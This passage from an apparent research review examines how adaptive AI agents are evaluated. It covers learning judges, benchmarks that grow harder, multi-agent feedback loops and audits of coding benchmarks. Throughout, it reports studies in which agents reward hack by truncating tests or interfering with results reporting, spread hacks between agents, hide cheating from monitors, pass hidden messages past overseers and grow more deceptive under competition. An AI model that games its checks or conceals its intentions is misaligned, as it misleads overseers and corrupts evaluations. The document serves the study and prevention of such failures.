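where $s_d$ is the score and $u_d$ is the evaluator's uncertainty about it. Take an evaluator that gives equal weight to tool use and progress. If tool use scores 0.9 with uncertainty 0.1, and progress scores 0.3 with uncertainty 0.3, their weights for the next stage become 0.31 and 0.69. A score as low as 0.3 also brings in a specialist language model to judge progress in that stage. Where everything has gone well, simple rules check the next stage at no model cost.

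The rules for these changes are fixed, and the judge learns nothing from one task to the next. Shi and colleagues also tested the system only on recordings of finished runs. Stopping agents at the points it marked would have saved 17.7% of the steps on one benchmark and 8.4% on another, but no agent ever responded to the system. The experiment therefore can't show what an agent would do if it learned that one poor stage brings closer scrutiny.

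The main result is that the scores of four models spread further apart under DynSTEER than when a judge scored each run as a whole. On one benchmark, the measure of spread rose by 85%. A wider spread doesn't make the scores more accurate. The order of the models also changed. On a set of software tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last of the four when the judge scored whole runs, but second under DynSTEER. Deciding which order was right would require an independent measure of the runs' quality.

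The shifting weights also make individual scores harder to compare. Suppose two agents both score 0.9 for tool use and 0.5 for progress in the second stage. An agent with equal weights gets 0.70 for the stage, but one with the weights of 0.31 and 0.69 carried over from a poor first stage gets 0.62.

### Benchmarks that grow harder

Benchmarks lose their value much as critics do. Once every agent solves most of the tasks, the scores no longer show which agent is better or where any of them fails. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, a system that writes new tasks based on the results of the last round. It started from 100 desktop tasks and, over four rounds, wrote harder or broader variants of each, along with new programs to check them.

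The average score of five agents fell from 60.6 in the first new round to 47.5 in the fourth, and the average run grew from 27.4 steps to 39.3. The agents didn't change, so the fall measures how much harder the test became. By the fourth round, the tasks covered 464 distinct software operations, up from 127 at the start.

A test built from certain agents' results could become harder only for those agents. To check this, the researchers used results from three of the agents to guide the design of new tasks and left the other two out. Between the first and fourth rounds, the scores of the two excluded agents fell by 12.0 and 13.4 points, within the range of 11.2 to 17.1 for the other three. The new tasks therefore seem to have become harder for agents in general.

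The checking programs had to change with the tasks, which could have introduced errors. The researchers had one language model write each program while another separately produced a finished task that should pass. Each then looked for faults in the other's work. People who reviewed 400 runs by one of the agents agreed with the programs' verdicts 84.0% of the time, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds. The remaining disagreements came mainly from things the programs couldn't observe or didn't check.

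In CUA-SEE, only the test adapts. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent and its benchmark change together. The agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In each generation, agents rewrite their own prompts, tools and working methods, and the system scores the new versions on 76 problems. If the best agent solves more than 30% of them, the system retires up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved. It replaces a retired problem with a harder one once the best agent has solved at least 70% of the problems at the old level.

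The first agent solved 12.7% of a separate set of 244 competition problems. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1%, and the benchmark had become more than three times as hard by the system's own measure. In a second run with a fixed benchmark, the best agent solved 32.0%. Li and colleagues argue that this score was lower because, once agents have mastered part of a fixed benchmark, selection mostly rewards small changes that preserve those solutions.

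The 13-point gap is less certain than it looks. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers tested nine agents from the changing benchmark but only two from the fixed one, which gave the first group more chances at a high score. Performance was also uneven. A ninth-generation agent solved just 11.9% of the separate problems, fewer than the agent that started the run.

### Shared blind spots

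The main objection to an evaluator that learns alongside the agent is that the two may stop correcting each other and settle on the same mistakes. In the Fudan survey, Wang and colleagues argue that joint adaptation often makes an evaluator's blind spots permanent and teaches the agent to game the evaluator.

ECHO shows how this could happen without any intent to deceive. Its critic receives the scoring rules and is told to treat the official score as correct and never question it. Suppose a company used ECHO to train its support agent, treating each month's work as one attempt and scoring it by the share of remaining users who were satisfied. The first attempt scores 74%. One critique leads to better answers and a score of 80%, which earns the critic a reward of 0.18. Another recommends the generic replies that drive away 30 users, which raises the score to 84.3% and earns 0.34. Training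 would therefore favour the second critique and the agent that followed it, and the critic would get better at finding such advice. Li and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that both models learn from the same reward model and can inherit its errors.

Direct evidence for this argument is limited. Wolf and colleagues studied what happens when a reward model is repeatedly retrained as the policy changes. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, retraining can reduce over-optimisation, where a policy's score keeps rising after its real quality has stopped improving, but only with certain choices about how to update the models and which data to carry over. This suggests that collusion isn't inevitable when the evaluator is updated, although careless updating may bring no benefit.

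The survey also relies on work by Baker and colleagues on coding agents. A monitor that read an agent's reasoning caught more cheating than one that had access only to its actions. But when training rewarded agents for satisfying the monitor, some learned to keep cheating while hiding their intentions from it. This shows an agent adapting to its evaluator, but not the two settling on a common error. A supporter of ECHO could cite the same result as a reason to keep updating the monitor.

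Retraining the evaluator creates a further risk, because the agent's outputs become its training data. Tong and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that a small amount of altered training data could plant a hidden bias in a language-model judge. The researchers altered the data themselves, so nobody knows whether an agent would learn to do the same through ordinary training. A fixed judge avoids this risk because it isn't retrained on the agent's outputs.

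Coste and colleagues found that a group of reward models was much harder to over-optimise than a single one, which suggests that over-optimisation comes partly from errors specific to individual models. Using several evaluators can reduce the effect of those errors, but not of errors that all the evaluators share. ECHO's critic and agent start from the same base model, so they may well share some errors before training begins.

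Another defence is to reward a model for attacking the evaluator. The survey recommends training "hacker models" to look for new exploits, and CUA-SEE's paired models do a limited version of this when they look for faults in each other's work. Unlike ECHO's critic, an attacker is rewarded for exposing an undeserved pass, but someone still has to recognise that the pass was undeserved.

### Keeping something fixed

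Defenders of joint training reply that the evaluator can change as long as some outside reference doesn't. In the Lean experiment, agents can rewrite nearly everything about how they work, but a proof counts only if a protected copy of Lean accepts it. The system ignores the agents' own claims of success and rejects proofs that contain placeholders or replace the theorem with a different one. Li and colleagues contrast this with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which also lets the evaluator and the standard of success change, because it is meant for tasks that may have no fixed answer. ECHO and RLAnything fall between the two, since their critics and judges learn but training doesn't alter the source of the final outcome.

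Interpreting the scores also requires a fixed reference. Suppose an agent solves 38 of 76 problems, the benchmark then gets harder, and the next agent solves 33. The lower score could be due to a worse agent or to the harder test. Running the old agent on the new test separates the two. If the old agent now solves 30, the new one is better by three problems, and the old agent's drop of eight is due to the test.

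The Lean system does this after each update and multiplies later scores by a difficulty coefficient, which in this example would be $38/30 \approx 1.27$. The new agent's 33 problems then count as about 42 on the old scale. Over 15 generations, the coefficient rose from 1.00 to 3.17.

This correction depends on a single agent. If the new problems are unusually hard for that agent, the coefficient will be too high, and the error carries over into every later generation. Choosing the best agent makes this error more likely, because the top score in any group probably includes some luck, and an agent that was lucky on the old problems will tend to do worse on new ones even if they are no harder. The separate set of 244 problems avoids these errors, so the 45.1% figure is more reliable than the adjusted scores.

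The same method works for a judge that learns. A developer can keep the old agent's outputs and have the new judge score them again, which shows how much of the rise in scores comes from a more lenient judge. This puts the scores on one scale, but it doesn't correct errors that both judges share. If both give high scores to generic replies, the comparison will show steady progress as the agent sends more of them. To find that error, the developer needs reference data that distinguishes satisfied customers from those who have left.

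### Telling correction from collusion

None of these experiments tests whether joint training corrects errors or hides them, because each uses its outside reference during training. A better experiment would withhold the reference until training ends. Lean would suit this well, since it can check any number of proofs reliably and with little compute.

Researchers could replace Lean during training with a language model that judges whether a proof is valid. One group of agents would train against a judge that never changes. A second would train alongside a judge that learns only from the agents' proofs and its own verdicts. The third group's judge would also learn from a small sample of proofs that Lean had checked. After every round, Lean would check all the proofs, but researchers would not use the results to train the second group or to choose which agents to keep in any group.

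If the second group's judge accepted 80 of every 100 proofs and Lean accepted 75 of them, the agent and judge would have improved together. If the judge accepted 80 and Lean only 40, they would have settled on a shared error. The third group would show how much outside checking it takes to prevent this. The researchers would need to repeat each arrangement many times, since a single run could produce either result by chance.

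Researchers could also swap judges between runs. If a judge from one run rejects invalid proofs that the judge from another run accepts, the second judge and its agent have developed an error specific to their run. If both judges accept the invalid proofs, the error probably comes from something the runs share, such as the base model.

A company can't use Lean to check customer support, but it could ask all 100 of its original users, including those who left, whether they got the help they needed, and keep their answers out of training. The share who said yes would rise above 74% if the agent and its judge were correcting each other, but if they were colluding, it could fall to 59% while the judge reported 84.3%.

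## The case for judging groups of agents together

An agent may meet other learners besides an evaluator that learns. A firm's pricing agent competes with other firms' pricing agents, and a coding agent may build on code that another agent wrote. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon deal with one another. Supporters of group-level oversight argue that if other agents make up much of an agent's environment, scoring each agent alone misses the feedback loop between them.

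### When the rival learns too

An agent learns from experience on the assumption that what worked before will work again. This assumption is reasonable if the agent is the only learner. When two agents learn at once, each one's best action depends on what the other has just learned, so experience with an earlier version of the other agent may be out of date. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

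An invented example shows the effect. Firms A and B share sales worth 100 in proportion to what they spend on advertising. If A spends $a$ and B spends $b$, A's profit is

$$100\,\frac{a}{a+b} - a,$$

and A's best choice is to spend $10\sqrt{b} - b$. Both firms start at 4. They then take turns to retrain their advertising agents against the other's latest spending.

| Step | A spends | B spends | A's profit | B's profit |
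|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 46 | 46 |
| A retrains | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| B retrains | 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| A retrains | 25 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| B retrains | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each time a firm retrains its agent, that firm's profit rises, first by 18, then 20, then 2, then almost nothing. Yet each firm ends up earning 21 less than at the start, because together they now spend 50 instead of 8 to divide the same sales. Testing A's final agent against B's original one would hide this loss, because A would earn 61 if B still spent 4.

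If both firms retrain at the same moment, each raises its spending to 16 and expects a profit of 64, but gets 34.

When each firm spends 25, neither can gain by changing its spending alone, so the pair has reached a kind of performative stability. Looking further ahead doesn't help either, because even an agent that predicted B's response perfectly would choose 25. If A went back to spending 4, B would respond with 16 and A would earn 16. MONA wouldn't prevent the race, because each retraining already optimizes only for immediate profit. A tamper-proof sales ledger wouldn't prevent it either, because it would only record the losses accurately.

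The firms can get back to 46 only if they all hold back, and whether that is desirable depends on who else it affects. Agreeing to advertise less may harm nobody, but agreeing to keep prices high takes money from customers. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude. An overseer who added up the stations' profits would count this as an improvement.

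### How groups of learners become unstable

The advertising race at least settles, but Hammond and colleagues describe several ways in which adaptive agents may not. One is an amplifying feedback loop, in which each agent's response makes the next one larger. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. If one bot always charged 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charged 30% more than the first, the price would rise by nearly 29% a round.

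Speed makes such loops harder to stop. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it.

Other groups of learners cycle through behaviours without settling. Q-learning finds the best policy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone, but it can cycle forever when several agents use it. Cycling may be harmless in itself, but it can undermine rules that assume the agents will settle. In some auctions, for example, bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them, but this can stop being true when automated bidders never settle.

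A group can also be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome. Some theoretical work finds that chaos becomes the norm as the number of learners grows, though Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among leading AI systems in early 2025. A small change, such as one more agent or a little more experimentation, can also abruptly change how a group behaves. A safe trial with ten agents might therefore be little evidence that a hundred would be safe.

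The last of these risks is auto-induced distributional shift among several agents, where each agent's adaptation changes the others' inputs. An agent that has practised negotiating with too few kinds of partner may be badly overconfident with a new kind. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for these instabilities comes from small abstract games and simple learning algorithms.

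### A hack that passes between coding agents

Experiments with language models show a more direct kind of influence. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's reward hacking can spread to others. They trained small open models on synthetic documents about weaknesses in a common testing program, and later rewarded them for passing that program's tests. The models learned to pass without solving the problems. Two of them then served as sources of reward hacking. The one built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly interfered with the reporting of results, and the one built on Gemma 3 12B mainly cut the tests short.

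The researchers connected these sources to agents built on 14 models that had not received this training. In the simplest arrangement, an agent saw up to ten of a source's programs before writing its own. The programs solved other problems, and the prompt described them as a team's earlier solutions that had passed the grader. In other arrangements, agents formed a chain, revised their code after failed tests, consulted a shared memory of past programs and results, or followed a plan a source had written in ordinary language.

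Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one. The table gives results for some of the models with the Qwen source. The first two columns give the share of an agent's programs that were hacks. The last column gives the share of problems on which the agent produced at least one hack while it and the planner revised their work.

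| Model | Saw ten programs | Shared memory | Followed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

With an ordinary planner, no model hacked on more than 1% of problems. Whether a model hacked depended on the route by which the trick reached it, as well as on the model. Llama never copied the Qwen source's trick on a first attempt or from shared memory, but it often followed a plan that proposed the trick. GPT-5.5 looked safe on first attempts, but when its first attempt failed and it could try again, it hacked in about a quarter of cases after seeing ten of the source's programs.

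In the chains, each agent saw only passing programs by the agent before it, so the source had direct contact with the first agent alone. Hu and colleagues work out when a rare hack will become more common along such a chain. Suppose a fraction $x$ of the shared programs are hacks and each agent sees $k$ programs. Its chance of seeing a hack is about $kx$. If it then produces a hack with probability $\theta_1$, and otherwise writes a passing program with probability $u_0$, the fraction of hacks among its own passing programs is about $\mathcal{R}x$, where

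$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

The hack spreads if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If an agent sees five programs and copies a hack 10% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.625 on easy problems, where the agent otherwise passes 80% of the time, and 2 on hard problems, where it otherwise passes only 25% of the time. Hacks spread more easily on hard problems because fewer honest solutions dilute them.

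The experiments fit this account. Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks over the full set of problems, but on hard problems several chains kept hacking after the source was gone. In one series of chains, agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more and more often. Their code comments also justified the hack more often, and a model rated the comments as increasingly persuasive. The sixth agent in these chains was a much stronger influence than the original Gemma source. Qwen3-235B hacked 87.1% of the time after seeing ten of the sixth agent's programs, compared with 15.6% after seeing ten programs from the Gemma source.

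The reasoning that agents wrote before their code did not reliably show what they were doing. Hu and colleagues examined this reasoning only in the models they had trained to hack. The two Qwen models disclosed the trick in about 70% of cases, while the Llama and Gemma models concealed it almost every time. One Qwen model could identify the tricks as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions, but when the researchers asked about its own use of them, it sometimes described them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

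A stricter test would have failed every one of these hacks, which is a fair argument for isolating the scorer. The experiment also made hacking likely by teaching the sources about the weaknesses. But developers don't know every weakness in their tests, and one who checked Claude Opus 4.7 alone would have had little reason to expect an 84.9% rate of hacking on a team.

### Winning an audience

Agents that share nothing can also push one another towards bad behaviour by competing for the same people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the versions and chose one. Training made the model more likely to write the version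 that the majority preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the comments.

They compared each trained model with its untrained version on new material. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback, with the gain measured in percentage points above a 50% win rate.

| Model and task | Gain in wins | False or misleading before | After |
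|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The increases varied widely. Qwen's false posts went from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. Llama's misleading pitches went from about 23 to 27, which may be noise, since repeated checks of the same untrained pitches ranged from 18 to 26. The paper's abstract makes the results seem more dramatic, partly because it reports relative increases and partly because its sales and election figures pair gains from one model or training method with harms from another.

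The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading pitches and populist campaign rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't.

This experiment involved less competition than its subject suggests, because each model competed with its own drafts during training, and neither a rival nor the audience learned in response. If two rivals both used the trained Qwen model for social media, each would win half the time, as they did before training, but the share of false posts would nearly triple. As in the advertising race, neither would keep the advantage that made the training worthwhile.

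### What an overseer of the group would measure

The most direct measure is the outcome that the agents produce together, including its effect on outsiders. In the advertising example, that means tracking total spending against total sales, which would reveal waste that doesn't appear in each firm's reports of successful retraining. For the social media models, it means counting false posts across all the rivals. For pricing agents, the overseer would need to include what customers pay.

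An overseer could also examine the messages between agents. In the Hugging Face incident, agents coordinated through messages that a test of one agent would never have produced. *Colosseum* (2026) is one attempt to audit cooperating agents for collusion. But reading the messages may not be enough. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without being detected by an equally capable overseer. The Gemma planner that Hu and colleagues trained sometimes presented a hack as an ordinary step in its plan.

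An overseer can measure the spread of a strategy by replacing one agent with a clean version and running the group again. Hu and colleagues did this with coordinating agents that assigned each problem to one of four coders. Several coordinators chose the hacking coder more often than their clean replacements did, presumably because that coder's record of passed tests looked better. The team then relied more on a hacking agent, even though the coordinators did not have to hack anything themselves.

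Estimates of $\mathcal{R}$ could then indicate how much review a group needs. Suppose $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and a reviewing agent blocks 60% of hacks before anyone else sees them. If it lets every honest program through, $\mathcal{R}$ falls to 0.8 and the hack dies out. If it also rejects half the honest programs, the remaining hacks make up a larger share of the programs that get through, so $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.6 and the hack still spreads. Even the strictest reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested rejected some correct solutions, and most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the weak test.

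Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require automatic pauses when a group's behaviour crosses a threshold, or limit how often agents update and how many may interact. A pause could interrupt a crash. Limiting updates would slow the advertising race, but the firms would still end up at 25 each.

### Who answers for a group

When a group of agents behaves badly, it may be hard to tell which one was at fault. With the same hacking planner, Llama 3.3 70B as the coder produced hacks on 40.9% of problems, and Claude Opus 5 on 2.0%. With an ordinary planner, neither coder produced any. The high rate required both the hacking planner and the Llama coder, so the people who built each could reasonably blame the other.

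Assigning legal liability is similarly difficult. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, but there is little case law on what developers and users should expect of agents. If courts can establish which parties are responsible, joint and several liability lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of them. This doctrine doesn't help when nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agents would do together.

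Testing groups also takes a lot of work. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and an agent's behaviour may depend on its past dealings with the others. Rival developers might have to test unreleased agents together, which they may refuse to do for commercial reasons. Hammond and colleagues think governments could help arrange such tests. Research has also concentrated on agents working alone. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, covers only single-agent systems and leaves the joint adaptation of agents and their tools as an open problem.

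Simulation is cheaper, but the simulated people have to behave enough like real ones. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulated economies in which households, firms and banks jointly create the conditions that each then responds to. Developers could use them to look for collusion or cascading failures before releasing an agent. The paper also cites evidence that language models show systematic biases in economic decisions, so a simulated market might show failures that wouldn't happen in a real one, or miss failures that would.

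El and Zou offer some evidence that a simulated audience can be realistic. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained Llama model and one by its untrained version. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This supports the simulated gain in persuasiveness, but it doesn't show that people would tolerate the false claims. Real customers can look up a product or return it, and El and Zou suggest that this might discourage fabrication.

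They also point out that the problem could shrink if people let AI agents shop for them, because a language model playing the customer would then closely resemble the real one. The resemblance would last until someone retrained the shopping agents to resist the sellers' pitches.

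## Can a fixed test predict behaviour inside the loop?

Testing groups of agents, simulating audiences and surveying users who have left all take more work than running an agent on a fixed set of tasks. Developers would save a lot of that work if a fixed test predicted how an agent behaves once its actions start to change its feedback. Defenders of fixed tests point out that anyone can repeat them and that scores are easy to compare because every agent faces the same tasks. Critics reply that these tests leave out how the agent responds to feedback and how the environment responds to the agent. In the 100-user example, a replay on the original users gave 74% and missed the 30 people who had left.

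A developer can add recorded feedback to a fixed test, but can't record in advance how users will respond to an agent they haven't used.

### What a fixed score can support

Xuan, Song and colleagues make the critics' case in their position paper *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (May 2026). They think fixed tests became dominant for good reasons. In translation or question answering, the prompt contains most of the evidence a judge needs, and the next question doesn't depend on the last answer. This stops being true once a system acts. A click on a website can reveal or hide later options, a tool call can change stored data, and a mistake may be repairable.

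An evaluation can be described as a procedure $E: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the evidence the evaluator accepts and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible judgements. In a fixed test, $\mathcal{X}$ usually contains final answers. In an interactive test, it contains whole runs, including the agent's actions, what it observed and what changed as a result. $E$ then has to change too, because someone must decide how much it matters that an agent took a risk, recovered from an error or confused the person it was dealing with.

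Under this definition, a test is interactive if what the system faces next depends partly on what it did earlier, and if this dependence matters to the judgement. A long conversation doesn't qualify if its questions were written in advance, though a single tool call may.

Xuan and colleagues mapped a selection of existing benchmarks and found that most record the whole run but score only whether the agent finished the task. Few measure whether it recovers from mistakes or copes with changed conditions, so testing an agent in a live environment doesn't guarantee a more informative score.

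Xuan and colleagues want interactive tests to supplement fixed ones, and they warn against making every evaluation an expensive simulation. The two sides therefore disagree more narrowly than usual, about which claims a fixed score can support. Xuan and colleagues support their position with argument and a survey of benchmarks, so answering the question also requires evidence from agents.

### Drift within a single run

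In-context reward hacking is the simplest case in which an agent's first response is a poor guide to its later ones. Wan and colleagues give it a formal definition. Let $\tau_t$ be the record of an agent's actions and observations up to step $t$, and let $R_h$ and $R_s$ be people's ratings of how helpful and how safe that record is, given the instruction $u$. In-context reward hacking occurs when

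$$R_h(u,\tau_t) > R_h(u,\tau_1) \quad \text{and} \quad R_s(u,\tau_t) < R_s(u,\tau_1).$$

Suppose an agent keeps rewriting a post to attract attention. Between the first draft and the fifth, its helpfulness score rises from 5 to 8 and its safety score falls from 9 to 6. A test that scores only the first draft will miss the drop in safety. A fixed test would, however, catch an agent that is unsafe from the start and never gets worse, which the definition doesn't count.

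Wan and colleagues gave language models two kinds of task. In one, the agent rewrote tweets over several rounds to increase engagement, as judged by GPT-3.5, and the researchers checked whether the tweets became more toxic. In the other, the agent used simulated tools from ToolEmu, where a bad action could leak private data or lose money, and the researchers used GPT-4 to check for unsafe behaviour.

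The proposed remedy, LCO, needs no retraining. Before acting, the model writes three to five safety rules for the task, such as not deleting protected files. It then generates several candidate actions, combines the best and rewrites the worst. GPT-4o chooses the candidate that best balances safety and usefulness, and the agent stops if every candidate breaks the rules.

| Model | Runs with rising toxicity | With LCO | Unsafe tool use | With LCO |
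|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 52.6% | 33.1% | 6.3% |

If toxicity only varied at random, it would rise in about half the runs, so LCO brought the drift down to roughly that level or below. On the tweets, the simpler method of telling the model to put safety before its goal did better than LCO for GPT-3.5 (42.1%) and Qwen (35.0%). The paper also gives two figures for GPT-4's unsafe tool use with LCO, 7.0% in the main comparison and 0.7% in the tests of the method's separate parts. Either would be a large improvement on 22.2%. LCO is slow, however. With three candidates at a time, an agent made about 24 model calls per task instead of 5.

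In another experiment, Wan and colleagues varied how many errors the simulated tools could return during a run. When the tools always worked, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without LCO each behaved unsafely in 10% of runs. When the tools could fail up to twice, GPT-3.5's rate rose to 32% and GPT-4's fell to 4%. The two models would have looked equally safe on a fixed test with reliable tools.

With up to three errors, GPT-3.5's rate dropped again to 8%, perhaps because it gave up before doing any harm. Judging by the percentages, each condition probably had about 50 runs, so the rise to 32% is unlikely to be due to chance, though some of the smaller differences could be. All four models in the table are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would drift.

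### When the feedback is wrong

Errors can also come from the tests that a coding agent uses to check its work. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail both. A model wrote a program and revised it over up to eight turns, seeing one failed test each time. It couldn't edit the tests, so it could do well only by keeping a correct program despite the failed tests.

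All six models tested solved fewer problems after revising their programs than at the first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse from turn to turn, although it kept improving on the original problems with correct tests. GPT-5 tended to go back and forth, changing its program to fit a wrong test and then undoing the change when it saw a correct one.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude reward hacked on more of the 184 problems than GPT-5 did, 57 (31%) compared with 30 (16%). But GPT-5 reward hacked in more individual turns, 879 compared with Claude's 698.

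Crude tricks, such as writing the wrong answer straight into the program, were fairly rare in most models. More often the model decided it had misunderstood the problem and changed its program to solve a different one. GPT-5 sorted the examples into categories and agreed with the researchers on 47 of the 50 they had checked by hand.

COBALT trains a model on recorded attempts at a problem. The model writes the next program in the sequence, and its reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. The table gives the number of turns with reward hacking for two small models. Those labelled "trained" also had an earlier round of ordinary reinforcement learning.

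| Model | Before training | Trained on accurate feedback | Trained on some faulty feedback too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |

Training on accurate feedback seems to have taught the models to trust feedback too much. Part of the increase in hacking may also have occurred because models that program better have more correct programs to spoil. Adding faulty feedback to the training data reduced the hacking by 90% in Qwen and 39% in R1-Distill.

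A test of first answers can miss differences that appear in later turns. On the altered problems, the two trained versions of Qwen solved 47.0% and 47.7% at the first attempt. By the last turn, the version trained only on accurate feedback had fallen to 41.4%, and the other had risen to 50.5%. The version trained only on accurate feedback did slightly better on a separate benchmark where the feedback was accurate. Chen and colleagues think the other version had become more cautious about feedback in general.

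This result arguably supports fixed tests, because the 184 altered problems are a fixed test that anyone can rerun. Such a test can measure how an agent responds to feedback once someone has thought of the feedback to include.

### Accepted solutions that were wrong

Anticipating everything is difficult even for ordinary programming tasks. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) audited solutions that five coding benchmarks had accepted. The solutions came from versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

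For each accepted solution, an auditing agent lists the task's requirements, looks for one that the solution may break, and writes a test for it. The test counts against the solution only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and a reviewing agent confirms that the instructions asked for the behaviour it tests.

| Benchmark | Accepted solutions | Failed the audit | Success rate before and after |
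|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

Some failures were plain reward hacking. In one task, the official test checked only that a compressed file was shorter than another. The agent cut off the end of its file, which made it short enough but unreadable. Other solutions left out a part of the task that no test covered, such as creating the database column where a new feature had to store its data.

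The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the failures. The audit could only lower the success rates, because it didn't look for correct solutions that the benchmarks had wrongly rejected. It is sometimes unclear whether a solution is bad or the instruction was vague. Yao and colleagues' rule identified 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as having at least one requirement that a reader might not have inferred, although Yao and colleagues did not fail solutions for missing those requirements.

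Their main results are for benchmarks, not individual models, so they don't show whether the audit would change the ranking of agents. If every agent lost a third of its successes, the order would stay the same. But suppose agent A has 60 accepted solutions and agent B has 55. If 30% of A's fail the audit and 20% of B's, A is left with 42 and B with 44.

Yao and colleagues also compared ways of finding the failures on three of the benchmarks. An existing method, SWE-ABS, strengthens the tests without using any agent's solutions, and it caught 9.9% of the solutions that failed the full audit. A reduced form of TestJack, which audits a few solutions to each task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest, caught 72.4% at 15% of the full audit's cost. About half the solutions that each method rejected had passed the full audit, so neither is a precise substitute for it.

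This is good evidence that testers find more faults after seeing what agents do. But it involves only half of a loop, because no agent had a chance to adapt to the new tests. If developers trained agents on those tests, the benchmark would evolve with the agents, and developers would again need something fixed to compare scores against.

### What four designs can detect

Developers have more than two options. The table compares four by whether the agent can alter what comes next.

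| Design | Can the agent alter what comes next? | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen inputs | No, apart from its own working files within a task | Skill at known tasks, and responses to feedback prepared in advance | Responses by users or other agents |
| Replay of recorded events | Only its own notes and earlier answers | How well the agent learns from new information over time | Any effect of the agent on events |
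| Simulated environment that responds | Yes, under rules the designers chose | Drift, side effects, and influence on simulated users or prices | Responses that the simulation leaves out |
| Monitored deployment | Yes | Real complaints, departures and changes in demand | What would have happened without the agent, unless some users never meet it |

*FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is a replay test. Agents receive news articles from January to March 2026 in the order they appeared, and forecast the answers to 330 questions about events in those months. Each simulated day they can search the latest news, see how earlier questions turned out and revise their forecasts. The best agent, GPT-5.5, ended with the right answer as its top choice on 25% of questions.

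Goel and colleagues chose forecasting partly because a forecast can't change the recorded events. Every agent therefore goes through the same three months, and the researchers don't have to guess what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. But an agent can still affect itself through its memory. Some agents wrote down lessons and reasons, later treated these notes as established fact, and made overconfident mistakes. A test that reset the agent after each question would not have revealed this loop.

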